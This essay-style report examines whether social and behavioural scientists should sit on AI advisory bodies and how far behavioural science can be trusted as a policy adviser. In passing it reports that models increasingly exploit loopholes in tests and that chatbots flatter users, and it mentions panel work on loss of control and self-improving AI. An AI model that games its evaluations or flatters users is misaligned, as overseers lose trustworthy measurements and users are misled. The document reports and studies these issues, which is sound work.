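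The selection process partly explains this. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the members were chosen for their recognised expertise in AI (UN News, 2026). According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the selectors also considered interdisciplinary perspective, geography and gender, and no nationality has more than two members. The call for candidates mentioned social science, but CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* lists it with health and climate under "applied AI", as if it were a field where people use AI rather than one that studies how AI affects people.

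More than 2,600 people applied, and the UN describes the applicants as multidisciplinary, so a shortage of candidates is unlikely to explain the low number of social scientists. But the UN hasn't said how many of the applicants were social scientists.

The EU's panel has more direct influence than the UN's, which doesn't set rules. The EU panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The Commission calls the panel's 60 members "leading technical experts" and lists their fields, which include testing what models can do, cyberattacks and measuring the computing power that goes into a model. Only broad entries, such as "emergent systemic risks", might cover effects on users. The members include the economist Jakub Growiec and, according to ELLIS (2026), ten researchers from ELLIS, a European network for AI research.

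The regulation that set up the panel would have allowed a different mix of experts. In it, the European Commission (2025) asked for people with "scientific, sociotechnical or technical expertise", and the "or" means that a panel with very little sociotechnical expertise could still meet the criteria.

The Commission gathers broader views through a separate Advisory Forum. The forum has 174 members from universities, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The EU's agency for fundamental rights has a permanent role in it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Social scientists can give their views through the forum, but the panel is responsible for alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. In October 2026, the panel held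 a special meeting on loss of control of models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself.

### Writers, advisers and reviewers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists people in several roles with different amounts of influence. The writers and the chair have full discretion over the content. Senior advisers and outside reviewers comment on drafts, and the writers use their comments "where appropriate".

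Sam Manning is the writer who is most clearly a social scientist. He measures the economic effects of advanced AI, according to a profile from Future Impact. There are probably others. Cameron Jones co-wrote the 2024 survey of research on persuasion by AI, and Patricia Paskov led the interviews with people who had run uplift studies. Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student in computation, cognition and language, is a borderline case. He worked on the section about what AI systems can do, according to the University of Cambridge.

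Social scientists are more common in the less influential roles. The 24 senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political scientist Helen Margetts and Nelson. The informal reviewers include the economist David Autor, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and Kobi Hackenburg, who led the trial of AI against champion debaters.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. They explain that a narrower report would complement the work of other bodies, including the UN panel. Nelson's role as an adviser didn't prevent the change, though it isn't publicly known whether she objected.

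The report's team was mostly technical, but the report still covers harms that social scientists study, with sections on manipulation, jobs and human autonomy. This counts against the simple version of the argument for membership, which implies that such a team would leave those harms out. Perhaps the reviewers and advisers had some influence, or perhaps computer scientists can see these risks for themselves.

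### Social scientists on the staff

The taskforce that worried Lazar and Nelson in 2023 later became AISI, which now employs behavioural scientists to do research. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, has been one of its research directors. Its Human Influence team studies how AI systems change people's attitudes and behaviour, and its Societal Resilience team studies the effects of widespread AI use. The alignment team has at least one cognitive scientist, Voudouris.

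Unlike members of an advisory panel, staff can notice a gap in the evidence, design an experiment to fill it and get access to the models. Researchers from AISI worked on the persuasion study and on the four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots. A team that only ran benchmarks probably wouldn't have produced either study. The two studies are better support for including social scientists in these bodies than anything in the panels' records, because the staff's interests visibly affected which harms the institute measured.

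AISI can measure a harm, but it isn't a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model. The nine AISI staff named in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* served as its secretariat, not as writers.

According to the OECD, the UK's Cabinet Office used behavioural science to build a toolkit for finding risks in how officials use AI, because technical safeguards, disclaimers and human oversight can miss them. In one case involving 6,000 government staff who used tools such as ChatGPT, the toolkit helped identify biased messages and employees who felt that AI was replacing them. A benchmark couldn't have found that employees felt this way, although a staff survey might have.

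### Technical knowledge first

The main objection to reserving seats for social scientists is that much of the panels' work is technical. The EU's panel has to advise on how to classify and test models. Bengio and colleagues report that models exploiting loopholes in tests has become more common. A panel that couldn't spot this might approve a worthless test, which could matter far more than leaving out a chapter on loneliness.

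Supporters accept that technical knowledge matters. The Stanford Center for Ethics in Society reports that, after the 2023 workshop at Stanford, Lazar called for deep technical work together with an equally thorough understanding of incentives and power. The disagreement is about priorities when places are limited. A panel with 40 or 60 places could add several social scientists and still have a large technical majority. It would also be better at catching a different kind of worthless test, such as an experiment with human participants and a badly chosen control group.

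A second objection is that a quota wouldn't guarantee useful advice. On the UN panel, a quota by discipline would count Teo, who qualifies as a social scientist under the rule used here but now runs a project that builds language models. It would leave out Kim, a computer scientist who studies how people interact with AI. An economist also might not be able to advise on emotional dependence, or a psychologist on unemployment.

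The objection is a good argument against quotas by discipline, but not against all quotas. The UN and the EU already limit how many members can share a nationality, and they consider gender balance. They could also name the knowledge they need, for instance by requiring several members who have run long studies of people using technology. That would admit people with Kim's kind of expertise without rewarding a degree for its own sake.

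### Whether a seat has changed a decision

No public record clearly traces a decision about AI to the presence of a social scientist. The best candidate is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House science office published in 2022 after Nelson had led the office for most of that year. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* explains that the blueprint treats safety as sociotechnical. The blueprint lists discrimination among the harms to prevent and calls for independent audits.

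A sociologist led the office that produced the blueprint, and it covered the harms a sociologist might be expected to include. But a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, helped write it, and it wasn't binding. Tech Policy Press also notes that the blueprint's view of safety comes from conventional safety science. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* similarly notes that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical methods. So an office led by a safety engineer might have produced much the same definition of safety.

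The British examples have the same weakness. The Cabinet Office toolkit and the competition authority's experiments show that public bodies use behavioural science, but a body can commission experiments from outside researchers without giving them a seat on it.

Panels could make it easier to tell whether social scientists affect their decisions by publishing early drafts, the comments on them and the reasons for leaving a harm out. Researchers could then see whether a social scientist proposed something that nobody else had, and whether the final version kept it. Researchers could also ask panels with different mixes of members to rank the same risks. If the rankings barely differed, the case for including social scientists would be much weaker.

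## Which discipline has authority over AI's effects on people

A panel that wants an expert on how AI affects people has to decide which field to recruit from. Psychologists, ethicists, interface designers and AI safety researchers all study these effects, and each group tends to describe them as the kind of problem its own members know how to solve.

The sociologist Andrew Abbott offered a general theory of this sort of rivalry in *The System of Professions* (1988). Most earlier researchers had studied one profession at a time, whereas Abbott looked at how professions in England, France and America competed. They compete for jurisdiction, a profession's recognised claim to be the one that defines and handles a kind of problem. To win it, members claim that they can diagnose the problem, reason about its causes and treat it. If people accept that heavy drinking is a disease, for example,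 they will look to doctors for a cure.

*The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on the theory, explains that Abbott thought abstract knowledge mattered so much because only a group with abstract theories can redefine a new problem as its own. His examples include doctors taking over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. Beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write codes of ethics, but they lack the abstract theories to do the same.

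Professions make these claims in the legal system, to the public and in the workplace, and they can succeed in one setting and fail in another. One profession doesn't always exclude the others. Abbott describes settlements in which professions divide the work, or in which one works under another or only advises it.

The theory fits AI imperfectly because most of the groups involved are research fields, and nobody needs a licence to study interfaces or AI safety. Of the five fields compared below, only clinical psychology is linked to a licensed profession, and its licences apply to people who treat patients, not to software.

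### Five accounts of the same user

The table uses Abbott's three steps to show how each field would probably describe a hypothetical woman who asks a chatbot for reassurance every night and has stopped ringing her sister.

| Field | Diagnosis | Explanation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction and user research | She overestimates what the chatbot can do | The interface suggests an understanding that the system lacks | Redesign the interface and test it with users |
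| AI ethics | A company profits from her loneliness, and she has no say in how | The company has far more power than its users | Audits, user involvement in design and a way to complain |
| Technical AI safety | The model flatters her instead of helping | Training rewarded the replies that people rated highly | Change the training and check that the improvement lasts through long conversations |
| Clinical psychology | She may have an anxiety disorder | Reassurance relieves anxiety briefly and so keeps it going | Assessment by a clinician, and perhaps therapy |
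| Behavioural science | She has a habit that is replacing help from other people | Each soothing reply rewards her for asking again | Trials of versions that encourage her to ring someone |

All five accounts could be true of her, and the last two overlap because both rely on psychological theories of learning. But a company is unlikely to pay for all five treatments, and if its managers see her situation as a design problem, they will probably never ask whether she is ill.

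*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Subjects that appeared mostly in the ethics papers included unfair treatment of racial groups, the environment and the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision. Those that appeared mostly in the safety papers included tampering with a system's reward signal and AI systems that improve themselves.

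Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list parts of the woman's problem under different fields, with emotional over-reliance on AI among their 60 ethics risks and sycophancy among their 56 safety risks. A researcher who reads only one literature could easily study one of these problems without the other.

### What behavioural science would add

In their open letter, Sacher and colleagues say that human-computer interaction, user research and AI ethics have important methods for evaluating usability, trust and interaction quality. They argue that behavioural science adds theories that predict and explain how repeated interaction changes people's thinking, emotions, motivation and behaviour. In Abbott's terms, calling a chatbot a "behavioural intervention" is a diagnosis that makes behavioural scientists the obvious people to consult.

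Sacher and colleagues cite only one source on the methods of these other fields, a set of 18 guidelines that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019. Seven of the guidelines are about use over time, so the field hasn't ignored repeated interaction. But those seven concern how the system should adapt to the user, such as by remembering recent exchanges and telling users about updates. A designer could follow all seven without learning how a year of use had affected anyone. This supports Sacher and colleagues' view that something is missing.

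It's less clear that behavioural science has the missing theory. The letter cites a 1996 book by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass for the idea that people treat machines as social beings. Reeves and Nass were communication researchers, and researchers in human-computer interaction have used their work ever since. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating software that advises doctors, also finds that researchers neglect how people respond to AI's recommendations. It lists theories of mental workload, trust in automation and technology adoption that could help, and describes them as scattered across several disciplines.

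Most of the tools Sacher and colleagues name are ways of labelling interventions or running trials, which people from any field could learn. COM-B, the model of capability, opportunity and motivation, is closer to a theory. In this model, people's behaviour can also change their motivation, so it can describe the woman's nightly habit. But it doesn't predict how many nights the habit takes to form, or whether a warmer voice would strengthen it or put her off.

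The best example in favour of social and behavioural scientists is the distinction between liking and wanting, which Kirk and colleagues borrowed from addiction research for their month-long chatbot trial. A usability test would have recorded that users enjoyed the chatbot less over time, but it might have missed that some of them wanted it more. However, the theory helped the researchers interpret a result they already had, which is easier than predicting one.

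### How ethics and safety researchers treat each other

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have seldom read each other's work, although disputes about jurisdiction can lead rivals to do so. A survey by Bo and colleagues found that the two communities differ over research with people. Bo and colleagues also trace both fields to technology ethics and safety engineering, and say they took their present form from the mid-2010s.

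Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort papers by how they deal with the other field. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they don't discuss its concerns. In compartmentalised coexistence, they acknowledge the other side but pursue a separate agenda. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements and look for problems to work on together.

A language model read the papers and scored each one from 1 to 4 for how directly it engaged with the other field and for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The shares below leave out 19 papers whose full text wasn't available online. The author calculated the disengagement row by subtraction.

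| Relationship with the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | 1.48% | 0.34% |

These figures probably make the two fields look more hostile than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a low score could result from either refusal or irrelevance. Someone writing about errors in face recognition may have no reason to mention machines that escape human control.

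The scoring is also uncertain. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't based on independent judgements.

Of the 163 papers that engage with the other field or combine ideas from both, about 31% discuss moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of the papers that don't. None of the 163 discusses robustness, meaning whether a system withstands attacks and unusual inputs. About three quarters of them, from both fields, question what safety evaluations can establish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote one paper's complaint that tests measure what a model does but can't measure its impact on human perception and behaviour. AI's effects on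 people may therefore be one of the easier subjects for the two fields to share.

### The behaviour of machines and the behaviour of people

The word "behaviour" adds to the confusion, because some researchers mean the machine's and others mean the user's. In *Machine Behavior*, published in *Nature*, Rahwan and colleagues (2019) called for a broad field to study how AI systems act, drawing on computer science and other sciences. In *Machine behavior needs to be an academic discipline*, Rahwan and Cebrian objected that a very narrow group of scientists was doing this work. They compared it to letting only physiologists study everything people do, including how the stock market functions.

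In their work on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues studied both machine behaviour and its effects on people. They counted how often chatbots sided with people who were in the wrong, which didn't require volunteers. They also used volunteers to test whether people became less willing to apologise after a chatbot sided with them.

Sacher and colleagues say that their letter is about AI's effects on people and that research on how AI agents behave is separate. They still cite the *Nature* paper to support the claim that AI influences people's decisions and habits. The citation is reasonable, since Rahwan and colleagues also wanted to study how machines and people shape each other, but it shows that the two subjects are hard to separate.

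*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 workshop, proposes a single field that would use behavioural science methods to assess AI systems, use AI to study people, and study what happens when people and AI interact.

The first part borrows heavily from economics. Suppose a researcher offers a model two ways of sharing money with a partner. Either each gets $6, or the model gets $10 and the partner gets nothing. If *w* is the weight the model gives to the partner's money, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to its own, the equal split is worth 6 and the selfish one is worth 10(1 − *w*). A model that chooses the equal split is acting as if *w* is above 0.4. The researcher can use that estimate to predict the model's choices elsewhere and test the predictions.

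The estimate may not hold elsewhere. According to the framework, a model can answer differently when someone rewords or repeats the question, and the company may replace the model between tests. A model may also recognise a famous experiment from its training data. The framework recommends reporting how answers vary across many wordings, which are much easier to test on a model than on a person.

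The three parts depend on each other. Researchers have to assess how a model behaves before they can trust it to stand in for people, and a trustworthy stand-in would let them study many more interactions. The health-chatbot trial shows why assessment has to come first. Its simulated patients varied far less than real ones, a failing that the framework describes as common in simulations of people.

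The proposal makes a very broad claim to jurisdiction. Its definition of AI includes clocks, and its subjects range from writing with a chatbot to wages and economic growth. It also differs from the open letter in its idea of behavioural science. Sacher and colleagues draw mainly on research into changing health behaviour, while the proposal relies more on games, preferences and welfare economics. An AI company that decided to hire a behavioural scientist would still have to choose between these two approaches.

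### Stanford's role as a meeting place

The workshop took place at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which has been involved in several of these efforts. OpenAI staff had helped organise a workshop there before the 2019 call for social scientists. The centre also hosted a year-long project on AI in practice, led by Jim Guszcza, a former chief data scientist at Deloitte. The project ended with a meeting in Italy in 2022.

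In a 2023 article for the Rockefeller Foundation, which sponsored the project, Guszcza called for "a new profession" to work alongside machine-learning engineers. He thought social scientists were needed before training, to help decide what data to collect and what the system should aim for. Afterwards, they would help fit its output into people's decisions, because an accurate diagnosis, for example, is useful only if the patient gets better. He also wanted users and other affected people to share in decisions. He dismissed much talk of human-level AI as ideology, a view many safety researchers would dispute.

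OpenAI wanted experimenters, Guszcza wanted a profession with its own training, and the 2025 group wanted to coordinate research that was already under way. The centre has brought people together, but they haven't agreed on who should be in charge.

The 2025 AI Behavioral Science workshop also had a commercial sponsor, MobLab, whose software runs social-science experiments in classrooms. Two of the five organisers, Walter Yuan and Stephanie Wang, co-founded the company, according to the workshop's website. The framework paper acknowledges the funding but declares no competing interest. A company like MobLab could benefit if the field grew, though the link gives little reason for suspicion.

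### What psychologists claim

The American Psychological Association (APA), which represents psychologists in the United States, has taken its case to all three of Abbott's audiences. In December 2024 it wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Harris (2025) quotes the APA's complaint that some chatbots don't have to show any evidence that they are safe or effective. In November 2025 Vaile Wright, an APA senior director, presented *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Wright, 2025) to a committee that advises the US Food and Drug Administration.

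The American Psychological Association has issued public advice on AI and adolescents, followed by its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). The advisory warns people not to use chatbots in place of a qualified professional. It also describes detecting harmful conversations as a "clinical safety issue" that requires psychologists throughout development.

The association's convention in August 2026 listed a keynote by Alison Cerezo, a psychologist who works in AI safety. The abstract, *Keeping Humans Safe in the AI Era*, goes further than the advisory by placing psychological science "at the center of model evaluation". It argues that checking whether AI products give correct answers is no longer enough, because they now respond to people in distress. That is a good reason to involve psychologists, but the abstract doesn't explain why they should be at the centre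 or give an example of an evaluation that a psychologist improved.

Clinical psychologists can offer a model of professional accountability that the other four fields can't. The American Psychological Association points out that licensed professionals follow a code of ethics, have to report potential harm to the patient or others, and answer to state boards. A board can discipline a psychologist who ignores a suicidal patient, but users have no equivalent body to complain to when a chatbot fails them.

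Clinical training prepares people to treat patients, usually one at a time, so a licence is much weaker evidence that someone can test AI. An unlicensed research psychologist might well design a better trial than a licensed therapist. A psychologist who helps write a chatbot's replies also doesn't become the therapist of everyone who reads them. Her professional duties would probably influence what she was willing to approve, but users wouldn't gain the protections that patients have.

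The association's members also have a stake in the outcome, because they could lose clients to chatbots or get jobs with developers. When the association released a guide for patients in June 2026, its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said that AI tools work best alongside a licensed professional, epocrates reported. That advice doesn't help people who can't find or afford one, and the association acknowledges in its advisory that a shortage of professionals and a lack of insurance are among the reasons people turn to chatbots.

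Some of the association's advice also needs testing. It asks developers to limit a chatbot's memory so that users don't feel they have a continuous relationship with it, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made little difference to attachment. The same advisory lists understanding a user's history as one of the abilities that mental health care requires and chatbots haven't been shown to have. A developer who limited a chatbot's memory would find it hard to give it that ability.

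### A user in crisis

Suppose a 19-year-old man has talked to a chatbot most nights for two months. One night he types that everyone would be better off without him. The company has to decide in advance how the chatbot will respond to a message like this, and each of the five fields has something to contribute to that decision.

A clinician would know what to ask a suicidal user, such as whether he has a plan and the means to carry it out, and when he needs immediate help from a person. Interface researchers would check whether someone in distress notices the helpline number and can reach it in one tap. Safety researchers would test whether the chatbot still responds properly after a long conversation, or when the user says he is only writing a story. Ethicists would ask whose distress the system fails to recognise, such as people who describe despair in another language or in terms that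 are rare in the training data. A behavioural scientist would examine whether the chatbot's reassurance over the previous two months had made him less likely to confide in a friend.

The contributions so far complement each other, and leaving any out would make the response worse. The clinician's questions are useless if the chatbot doesn't ask them, and a chatbot that reliably followed a badly written script would repeat the same mistake every time.

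The fields begin to conflict over whether the company should alert anyone. A therapist may have to report that a patient is in danger, so a clinician might want the chatbot to do something similar. An ethicist would worry about privacy and about police going to the wrong address. The association itself notes that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people, who might stop confiding in it if they knew it could report them.

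The number of users makes this harder. Suppose that in one week 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and that the company's software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people who are in crisis and 9,990 who aren't, so about one alert in 12 would be correct. A therapist with 30 patients doesn't face this problem. If the company sent help in response to every alert, most of it would go to people who hadn't asked for it and didn't need it. A false alarm would do much less harm if the company instead offered each flagged user a conversation with a trained person.

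They might also disagree about how to find the best reply. A behavioural scientist would want to randomly assign users to two versions and see which leads more of them to contact someone. A clinician could reasonably refuse if she thought one version was unsafe. Medical researchers deal with this by comparing only treatments that meet a minimum standard, and the same rule could work here. Clinicians would set the standard, and behavioural scientists would run trials of the replies that meet it.

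This would be a division of labour of the kind Abbott described, with clinicians in charge of the emergency and behavioural scientists in charge of studying the months before it. It would give nobody authority over AI's effects in general, and it wouldn't suit a chatbot that makes people a little more stubborn, since no clinician is needed there. The clinicians would also need the power to delay a release if the chatbot fell below their minimum. Without that power, they would only be advisers, and the company would still decide what happens when the man types his message.

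## How far behavioural science can be trusted as a policy adviser

An AI company would want to know how often behavioural scientists' advice is right before letting them choose which replies to test. Sceptics can point out that many of the discipline's published findings do not replicate, and that the effects that do tend to be much smaller in practice than in journals.

### Findings that fail or shrink

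Replicating a study means running it again with new data to see whether the result reappears. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could and had their plans reviewed in advance. The typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. They found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original for 151 findings (55.1%).

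The replications were part of SCORE, a project in which 865 researchers analysed 3,900 papers (The New York Times, 2026). A biologist outside the project told the newspaper that the replication rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies. The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *Should We Trust Social Science Research?* reports that the effects that replicated were only about half their original size. Psychology ranked near the middle of the fields and economics last, so a company would not avoid the problem by hiring economists instead.

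The 55% figure is easy to misread, though. Tyner and colleagues also tried 13 ways of defining a successful replication, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. They expected effects to shrink somewhat, because they replicated only positive results, and a study is more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated the effect. By the author's calculation, a replication with a 99.6% chance of detecting the original effect has only about a 64% chance of detecting an effect half as large. Some of the failed replications probably tested effects that are real but smaller than first reported.

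López-Nicolás (2026) reached a similar view in *Evaluation of replication success* after reanalysing the data. One original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether an effect exists. Methods that combine the two and correct for bias in the original ruled out "no effect" in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs, but their estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. So most of these effects probably exist, but a policy planned around the published effect sizes would achieve less than expected.

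Nudges have had much smaller effects in government trials than in those published in academic journals. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by rewording a tax reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, an increase of about a third. In the government trials, it raised the share by 1.4 points, an increase of 8%.

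DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Suppose, for example, that 17.5% of people respond to an ordinary letter and a better one would raise this by 1.4 percentage points. A researcher who tests the new letter on 200 people per group will get a significant result only if it happens to beat the ordinary one by about eight points or more, which would occur in roughly one trial in 20. If journals publish only that trial, readers will think the new letter's effect is about six times as large as it is.

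### Forecasts of social change

Some of the calls rest on predictions about society, such as the worry that chatbots will gradually make people less willing to seek help. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how well social scientists make predictions of this general kind.

In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of US data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. They could choose which measures to forecast, month by month, for the next year. In November, 120 teams forecast the following six months with more recent data. The organisers scored each forecast as:

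score = average size of the forecast's errors ÷ average month-to-month change in the earlier data

A score above 1 means the forecast missed by more than the measure had usually moved in a month. In the first tournament, the scientists' average score was above 1 for nine of the 12 measures. This is a harsh standard, because the usual monthly movement was calculated from data before the pandemic and the forecasts covered its first year.

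The other comparisons are fairer. The organisers gave the same data to 802 members of the public and applied three simple statistical methods to it: the historical average, a straight trend line and a random walk, which projects the latest value forward with random changes. The scientists beat all three methods on one of 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They did significantly better than the public on four of the 12.

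About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament they did no better than the public. Teams that modelled the data did better, and simple models did better than complicated ones. Having published on the subject helped a little. The scientists' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy, which is worrying for a policymaker inclined to believe the more certain of two experts.

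### Advice in a pandemic

COVID-19 is the nearest precedent for the current offers of help. Like AI, it was a new problem that affected almost everyone and depended heavily on how people behaved, and many behavioural scientists volunteered advice. According to PsyPost (2023), psychologists often made predictions in the media on subjects outside their expertise.

The best-known dispute in Britain was over "behavioural fatigue". In March 2020, officials defended holding back stricter measures partly by arguing that people would soon tire of them. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter questioning whether enough was known about such fatigue and asking the government to publish its evidence. Members of the government's behavioural advisory group later said that the idea hadn't come from them.

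Unlike a study that doesn't replicate, this failure involved a claim that had acquired the authority of behavioural science even though the public couldn't check which studies, if any, supported it. Sceptics can fairly say that a loose claim about behaviour was used to justify a decision on which lives depended. But the open letter challenging the claim came from behavioural scientists, and a government with none to consult might have heard no objection.

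The following month, 42 academics from eight countries, led by the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, published a review of what behavioural science could contribute to the pandemic response. Other papers cited it more than 3,000 times in two years, and governments explicitly based policies on its ideas.

IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues (2020), a group of mostly psychologists, argued against this in *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy*, saying that their field's usual methods made it hard to know whether such advice would do more good than harm. Most participants were students in rich Western countries. Studies often measured questionnaire answers that nobody had linked to behaviour, and used too narrow a range of materials to show that a result would apply more widely.

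IJzerman and colleagues proposed nine "evidence readiness levels", adapted from the scale that NASA uses to judge whether a technology is ready to fly.

| Level | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Defined the problem with the people who would put a solution into practice |
| 2 | Asked people in the intended setting how local conditions might matter |
| 3 | Reviewed the existing studies systematically and checked them for bias |
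| 4 | Checked that the materials and measures are valid in that setting |
| 5 | Weighed the possible benefits and harms with local experts |
| 6 | Estimated the effect in a pilot sample |
| 7 | Tested whether the effect varies between people and settings when little is at stake |
| 8 | Done the same when more is at stake |
| 9 | Applied the solution in the real setting or crisis, while continuing to evaluate it |

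They call advice at level 3 or below an educated guess, and would speak with confidence only from level 7. Until their evidence reaches that level, researchers should tell policymakers which level it has reached, because readers tend to ignore words such as "may" and "could". Université Grenoble Alpes, where IJzerman worked, called this a "warning label".

IJzerman and colleagues also wrote that behavioural scientists should concentrate on "earning the credibility that legitimates a seat at the policy table" rather than asking policymakers to recognise their value. This advice bears directly on the demand for places on AI panels.

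### What the later check counted as support

*A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19* (Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues, 2024) was an unusually thorough test of 19 claims from Van Bavel's review. A team of 33 original authors and a team of 39 people who had played no part in the review assessed 747 articles that bore on the claims. Both teams found support for 16 of the 18 claims that anyone had studied. None of the effects ran in the opposite direction to the claim.

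This result is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers counted a claim as supported if the best available evidence pointed in the predicted direction. They didn't give extra weight to studies that could show cause and effect. They reasoned that policymakers don't usually do so, and that it might have sidelined valuable field studies. Ten of the 16 supported effects were small.

Ruggeri and colleagues say that researchers had tested 13 of the claims only in surveys or limited laboratory settings, but the paper's tables list ten such claims and eight with real-world evidence.

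| Claim with real-world evidence | Reviewers' verdict |
|---|---|
| Cultures that put freedom before security have more trouble coordinating | Medium effect |
| Political polarisation disrupts efforts against the pandemic | Medium effect |
| Sources that an audience trusts can spread health messages effectively | Medium effect |
| Preparing people for misinformation helps them resist it | Medium effect |
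| Keeping in touch online reduces some harms of isolation | Small effect |
| Messages that appeal to social consensus or scientific norms persuade people | Small effect |
| Messages that stress benefits to the recipient persuade people | No effect |
| Messages that stress protecting others persuade people | No effect |

The first two claims describe obstacles but don't tell a government what to do about them. The last three would have been the easiest for a health ministry to turn into public messages, and they did worst. Even the verdict on social consensus is generous, because the reviewers noted that a field study had failed to reproduce the small benefit found in surveys and online experiments.

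In *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT*, Collins (2023) accepts that the 2020 review was sober but objects to treating one paper's success as the whole field's. He gives the example of Cass Sunstein, who co-authored both the review and the later check. On 29 February 2020, Sunstein wrote that many people were more frightened of the virus than they had reason to be, citing an experiment in which 156 undergraduates faced electric shocks. Four weeks later, he wrote that people couldn't be too careful.

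A single newspaper column is as unrepresentative as a single review, and Collins chose this column because it was wrong. Nobody appears to have made a fair count, which would need a broad sample of what behavioural scientists told governments and the public in 2020, including the work of behavioural insights teams.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of IJzerman and colleagues replied that NASA can postpone a launch, but a government in a crisis must act. *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, by the head of a team that does behavioural research for governments, argues that policymakers rarely discuss technical robustness and instead ask whether there is time and money to gather evidence and whether the public will accept the result. The reply also points out that medicine has replication problems too, yet nobody concludes that medical science is unsuitable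 for policy.

The same reply cites governments' use of behavioural evidence on handwashing as a success based on solid science. Ruggeri and colleagues later reported that studies had found handwashing to have little or no effect on the spread of COVID-19, particularly compared with masks and vaccines. Both statements can be true, because behavioural scientists may have been good at getting people to wash their hands when promoting a different behaviour would have been more useful. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it refined a disclaimer until every user read it, but reading it didn't make anyone safer.

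Białek, Kowal and colleagues, in *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets*, argue that behavioural science should be judged against what a government would do without it. If officials will try to influence the public anyway, weak evidence is better than intuition. They also argue that a poor intervention will usually be useless rather than harmful, because failed replications tend to find no effect rather than the reverse of the original result. In one collection of 194 psychology replications, significant results in the original direction outnumbered those in the opposite direction by 25 to 1.

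That argument is persuasive for choosing between two posters, but not for advice to do nothing. If officials delay a lockdown because they wrongly expect fatigue, or readers relax because an expert wrongly says their fear is exaggerated, people can die even though no intervention has backfired. In AI, having a chatbot suggest that users ring a friend carries little risk even if the evidence is weak, but telling a regulator on equally weak evidence that a companion chatbot is safe could leave many people exposed to harm.

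### Reforms since 2018

Supporters can also say that the discipline has changed since the papers in Tyner's sample appeared. More researchers now preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data so that they can't choose whichever analysis gives the best result. Many laboratories also run the same study and pool their results.

IJzerman and colleagues compare this with the history of genetics. An early study of a gene's link to depression used genetic material from 52 patients, and later work contradicted it. Geneticists then formed large consortia, and some of their recent studies include over a million people. The closest equivalent in psychology is the Psychological Science Accelerator, a standing network of laboratories. IJzerman and two of his co-authors sit on its board, but they say it needs substantial improvement before it can produce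 evidence at level 7.

A recent check suggests that the reforms are incomplete. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams tried to reproduce the results of 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 in one of psychology's leading journals. This is an easier test than replication, because the teams used the original data and only had to get the same numbers. Starting from each article's final dataset, they fully succeeded in 58.2% of cases and failed completely in 9.0%. Starting from the raw data, they fully succeeded in 28.4% and failed in 37.3%.

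Most of the trouble lay in the steps between the raw data and the final dataset, such as deciding whom to exclude. An outsider can't check a result that nobody can reproduce, though it may still be right. Preregistration alone wouldn't help, since a researcher can follow her plan and still leave no usable record of how she cleaned the data.

### Testing is easier than forecasting

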